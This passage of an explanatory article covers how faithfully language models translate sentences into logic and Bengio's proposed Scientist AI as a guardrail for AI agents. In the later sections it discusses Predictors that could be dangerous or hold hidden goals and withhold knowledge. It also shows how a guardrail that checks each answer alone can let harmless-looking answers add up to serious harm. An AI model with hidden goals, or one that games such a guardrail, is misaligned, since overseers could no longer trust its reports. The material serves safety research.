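| DeepSeek v3 | 81 / 58 | 100 / 45 | 93 / 60 | 83 / 67 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 94 / 49 | 99 / 74 | 93 / 52 | 86 / 78 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 49 / 67 | 98 / 90 | 90 / 56 | 72 / 54 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 Lite | 41 / 75 | 100 / 100 | 90 / 73 | 68 / 45 |

Direct answers were more accurate than the solver's in 15 of the 20 cases, though in one of them by only 0.2 points. The solver helped most on ProofWriter, where it raised the weakest model's accuracy by 35 points but lowered DeepSeek R1's by 45. Ganguly and colleagues attribute the solver's failures to errors in formalisation, since Z3's deductions from its input are sound.

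These scores measure whether answers are correct, so they are only indirect evidence of whether translations preserve meaning. A wrong translation can produce the right answer by luck, and a faithful one can fail because the original sentence omits common knowledge that the solver needs. The models also date from early 2025 or before, and current ones are much stronger, so the scores should not be taken as today's error rates. The scores do show that a sound solver can make a system less accurate. But they cover only strict logic, so they don't measure how well language models choose weights or probabilities.

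One of the test sentences was "Everyone who studies math or physics and works hard will succeed", and language models formalised it in several ways. It has two readings:

- If you study maths or physics, and you also work hard, you will succeed.
- If you study maths, or if you study physics and work hard, you will succeed.

Under the second reading, a lazy maths student succeeds. Either formula is valid, and a solver would accept both.

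Ganguly and colleagues used this variation to predict which answers were wrong. They had a model write several programs for the same question and measured how much the grammar of the programs varied. For o3-mini on ProofWriter, this measure separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.93, where 0.5 is chance. For Gemini Flash 2.0 Lite on the same collection, the AUROC was only 0.54. Combining several signals and declining to answer the most doubtful questions reduced errors by 14% to 100%. The method can't catch a mistake that the model makes every time.

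### What a proof checker leaves open

AI systems now write long machine-checked proofs, so producing formal text is no longer the main obstacle. A proof checker confirms that each step follows from the definitions and earlier steps, but it cannot confirm that the definitions match what anyone intended. Suppose a company wants proof that its drones never fly over crowds, and a language model defines a crowd as a registered public event. Every step of the proof could be correct, and the drones could still fly over a packed beach.

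Researchers call the missing property faithfulness, which here means that the formal statement preserves the meaning of the informal one. (The faithfulness of explanations is a different property.) Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, object that most automatic tests give one verdict for a whole statement, without showing which phrase went wrong. Their benchmark labels the faithfulness of 4,982 links between phrases and pieces of formal text across 460 items, or almost 11 links per item. If a translator got 99% of the links right and its errors were independent, about one item in ten would still contain a mistake. They also found that links that depend on context are hard to recover, and built a second set of 146 items with the context and assumptions withheld.

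Even a human can't judge a formula against its sentence without a description of what the formula's symbols mean, according to *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026), which supplies verified annotations for two standard collections of sentences paired with formulas. In Wong and colleagues' family program, for example, "(son-of? 'dana x)" means that Dana is the son of x, but a reader without that description could easily think x is the son of Dana. The survey *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) reports that researchers have not even settled on one formulation of the translation task.

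*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) describes a method that generates several candidate translations of a claim about a computer program, such as a comment that a function never lowers an account balance, and ranks them. The software first checks that each candidate compiles. It then runs the function on many automatically generated inputs to see whether the candidate causes errors or is false. Finally, a language model describes the candidate in English to show how well it covers the original claim.

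Both kinds of check can mislead an auditor. If the function has a bug that sometimes lowers the balance, the faithful translation will fail the tests, while a weaker one that permits the bug will pass. Translating back into English can also restore an ambiguity, so both formulas about maths and physics could come back as the original sentence and look like perfect matches. Test cases would be safer here, because a person can say, without reading either formula, whether the lazy maths student should succeed.

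### Probabilities for sentences: the Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI would avoid much of this translation by attaching probabilities to statements in ordinary language. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed it as an alternative to AI agents. It would explain data and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals. People could use it for research or to block an agent's dangerous actions.

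In the 2025 design, a world model generates theories, which are causal models with as few parts as the data allow. These theories name hidden causes in language or mathematics. An inference machine answers questions by averaging over the theories, weighting each by its posterior probability. A neural network approximates this average and should converge to it with more computing power. The design is close to Level 2 on the Guaranteed Safe AI scale but short of Level 3, which requires a full human audit.

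*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) specifies the design more formally. A step called "contextualisation" first separates facts from claims in the training data. If a Flat Earth Society web page claims that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, the system records as fact only that the Society stated this in 2025. Measurements, proven statements and the results of computations may enter as facts. For every claim, the system also adds a hidden statement that the claim is true, and a neural network called the Predictor estimates the probability of that statement. A second component, the Explainer, proposes further hidden statements that might account for the data. The Predictor assigns probabilities to these too, and the system can average over several sets of them to reach its answer.

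Suppose two laboratories report that a compound lowers blood pressure. The Predictor starts from a probability of 0.5 that the effect is real. It gives each laboratory a 0.9 chance of reporting the effect if it is real and a 0.2 chance if it isn't. If the laboratories worked independently, the effect is real with probability 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.04) = 0.95. The Explainer then proposes that the second laboratory may have copied the first, and the Predictor gives this a probability of 0.5. The two reports now have probability 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.855 if the effect is real and 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.12 if it isn't. The probability that the effect is real therefore drops from 0.95 to 0.88.

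### What a reader of the Scientist AI could see

The system can return its hidden statements along with the answer. A pharmacologist could then dispute the suggestion of copying without knowing logic or neural networks. This is an advantage over a list of Markov logic weights.

The numbers 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2, however, come straight from the Predictor. In DeepProbLog's terms, every statement is a neural predicate. The 2025 proposal would let users ask for more detail about any part of an explanation, but they would get more statements, with more numbers from the same network. The Explainer also determines what the reader doesn't see. If it omits the possibility of copying, the reader gets a tidy argument for 0.95, and people find missing steps hard to notice.

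It also matters whether the system used the explanation to reach its answer. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) write in *The Scientist AI*, an overview from Bengio's nonprofit LawZero, that predictions must flow through an interpretable causal model. But the later design by Bengio and colleagues also allows the Predictor to answer without the Explainer. An explanation produced after such an answer would be a reconstruction. In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues conceded that the intuitive answer, often the more precise one, "will generally remain uninterpretable". They compared it to the quick judgements of a physicist who knows the equations for flowing water but doesn't work through them in daily life.

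The statements may still not mean what they say if the network has learned a reasoning shortcut, like the car that reports pedestrians as red lights. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues reply that the Scientist AI has to use words in far more contexts. "Red light" would appear in traffic laws, accident reports, translations and physics lessons, and a network that gave it a hidden meaning would predict many of them badly. This is the same remedy as training on several tasks that share symbols, but on a much larger scale. It should work well for common words. When there is little evidence about a statement, they say the system should express uncertainty or decline to answer. They suggest testing meanings with paraphrases, translations and contradictions, but do not report such tests.

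### What the safety argument assumes

The safety argument is about the Predictor, and asks how likely training is to produce a dangerous one. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit, even behind a guardrail that withholds risky answers. Bengio and colleagues group possible Predictors by how well they score in training, and prove that

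P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The proof is short, and the result depends almost entirely on C and R, neither of which anyone can compute directly.

They expect R to be small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and C to be small because training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers on the world, so nothing steers it towards the dangerous cases. They admit this second property is hard to test from outside. The table lists the main assumptions behind the claims of accuracy and safety.

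| Assumption | What could happen if it is false |
|---|---|
| The best explanations of the data involve facts about the world as well as what people said | The Predictor reports what people tend to claim |
| Statements keep their intended meaning, even in fields with few direct measurements | Readable explanations mislead |
| The Predictor gets close to the correct posterior on the questions people ask | It makes confident mistakes |
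| Dangerous Predictors are rare at every level of training performance | The bound is too high to be useful |
| Training does not favour dangerous Predictors by accident | A rare kind of network becomes common |
| The guardrail limits harm over the whole period of use | Harmless-looking answers add up to serious harm |

The last assumption is necessary even if every probability is correct, because the guardrail checks each answer separately. Suppose it allows any answer that raises the log odds of a disaster by less than 0.01. If 500 answers each came close to that limit and their effects added up, the odds would rise by a factor of almost e^5, or about 148. A one-in-a-million risk would become about one in 6,700. Bengio and colleagues note the problem and suggest a risk budget for the whole period, but leave the details to future work. The argument does not cover misuse or harm from mistakes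 due to too little data.

### Objections and replies

The argument that dangerous Predictors are rare is easiest to challenge in its numerical example. Bengio and colleagues imagine the Scientist AI as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. For the chatbot to harm 100 users over 100 critical turns each, the guardrail would have to misjudge safety 10,000 times. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made them all would be 10^−20000. But errors in a neural network often have a common cause, and if a single misunderstanding of "severe harm" produced all 10,000, the share would be 1%.

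Bengio and colleagues stress that the figure is only an illustration and that their theorem does not assume independence. In an appendix, they acknowledge that dangerous Predictors could be much more common if harmful errors coincide with changes that barely affect the training score. They propose searching for dangerous Predictors among networks with similar scores. The search could refute the assumption by finding many of them, but it could not prove the assumption.

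Another objection is that the network may have knowledge it never puts into words. Researchers call getting a model to report such knowledge truthfully "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK). Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they solve this problem only in part, because the Predictor may contain representations that no statement expresses. They reply that a hidden goal would still have to appear in the explanations or cause a long series of coordinated errors, and that their theorem makes the second case improbable. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argues that the system might withhold knowledge but would not lie, so people could trust it when it expressed high confidence. This would be enough for some guardrails, but not for a full audit.

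Critics also doubt that the approach will work in practice, and expect it to arrive too late, because frontier models improve quickly and are expensive to match. Bengio told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that training an honest system only requires changing the training objective and how the data is processed. According to the 2026 paper, the method should also work with the same network designs, data and computing power as ordinary language models. But the Predictor is supposed to start from scratch rather than from an existing language model, so somebody would have to pay for a full training run.

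The papers report no prototype results that could settle these disputes. Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualisation must achieve but give no finished algorithm, and they list empirical validation as future work. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues described the project as under way, with plans to evaluate each component as they go. As a cheaper first experiment, Bengio and colleagues suggest fine-tuning an existing language model on contextualised data to gather evidence on safety and accuracy, although the finished system would not be built that way.
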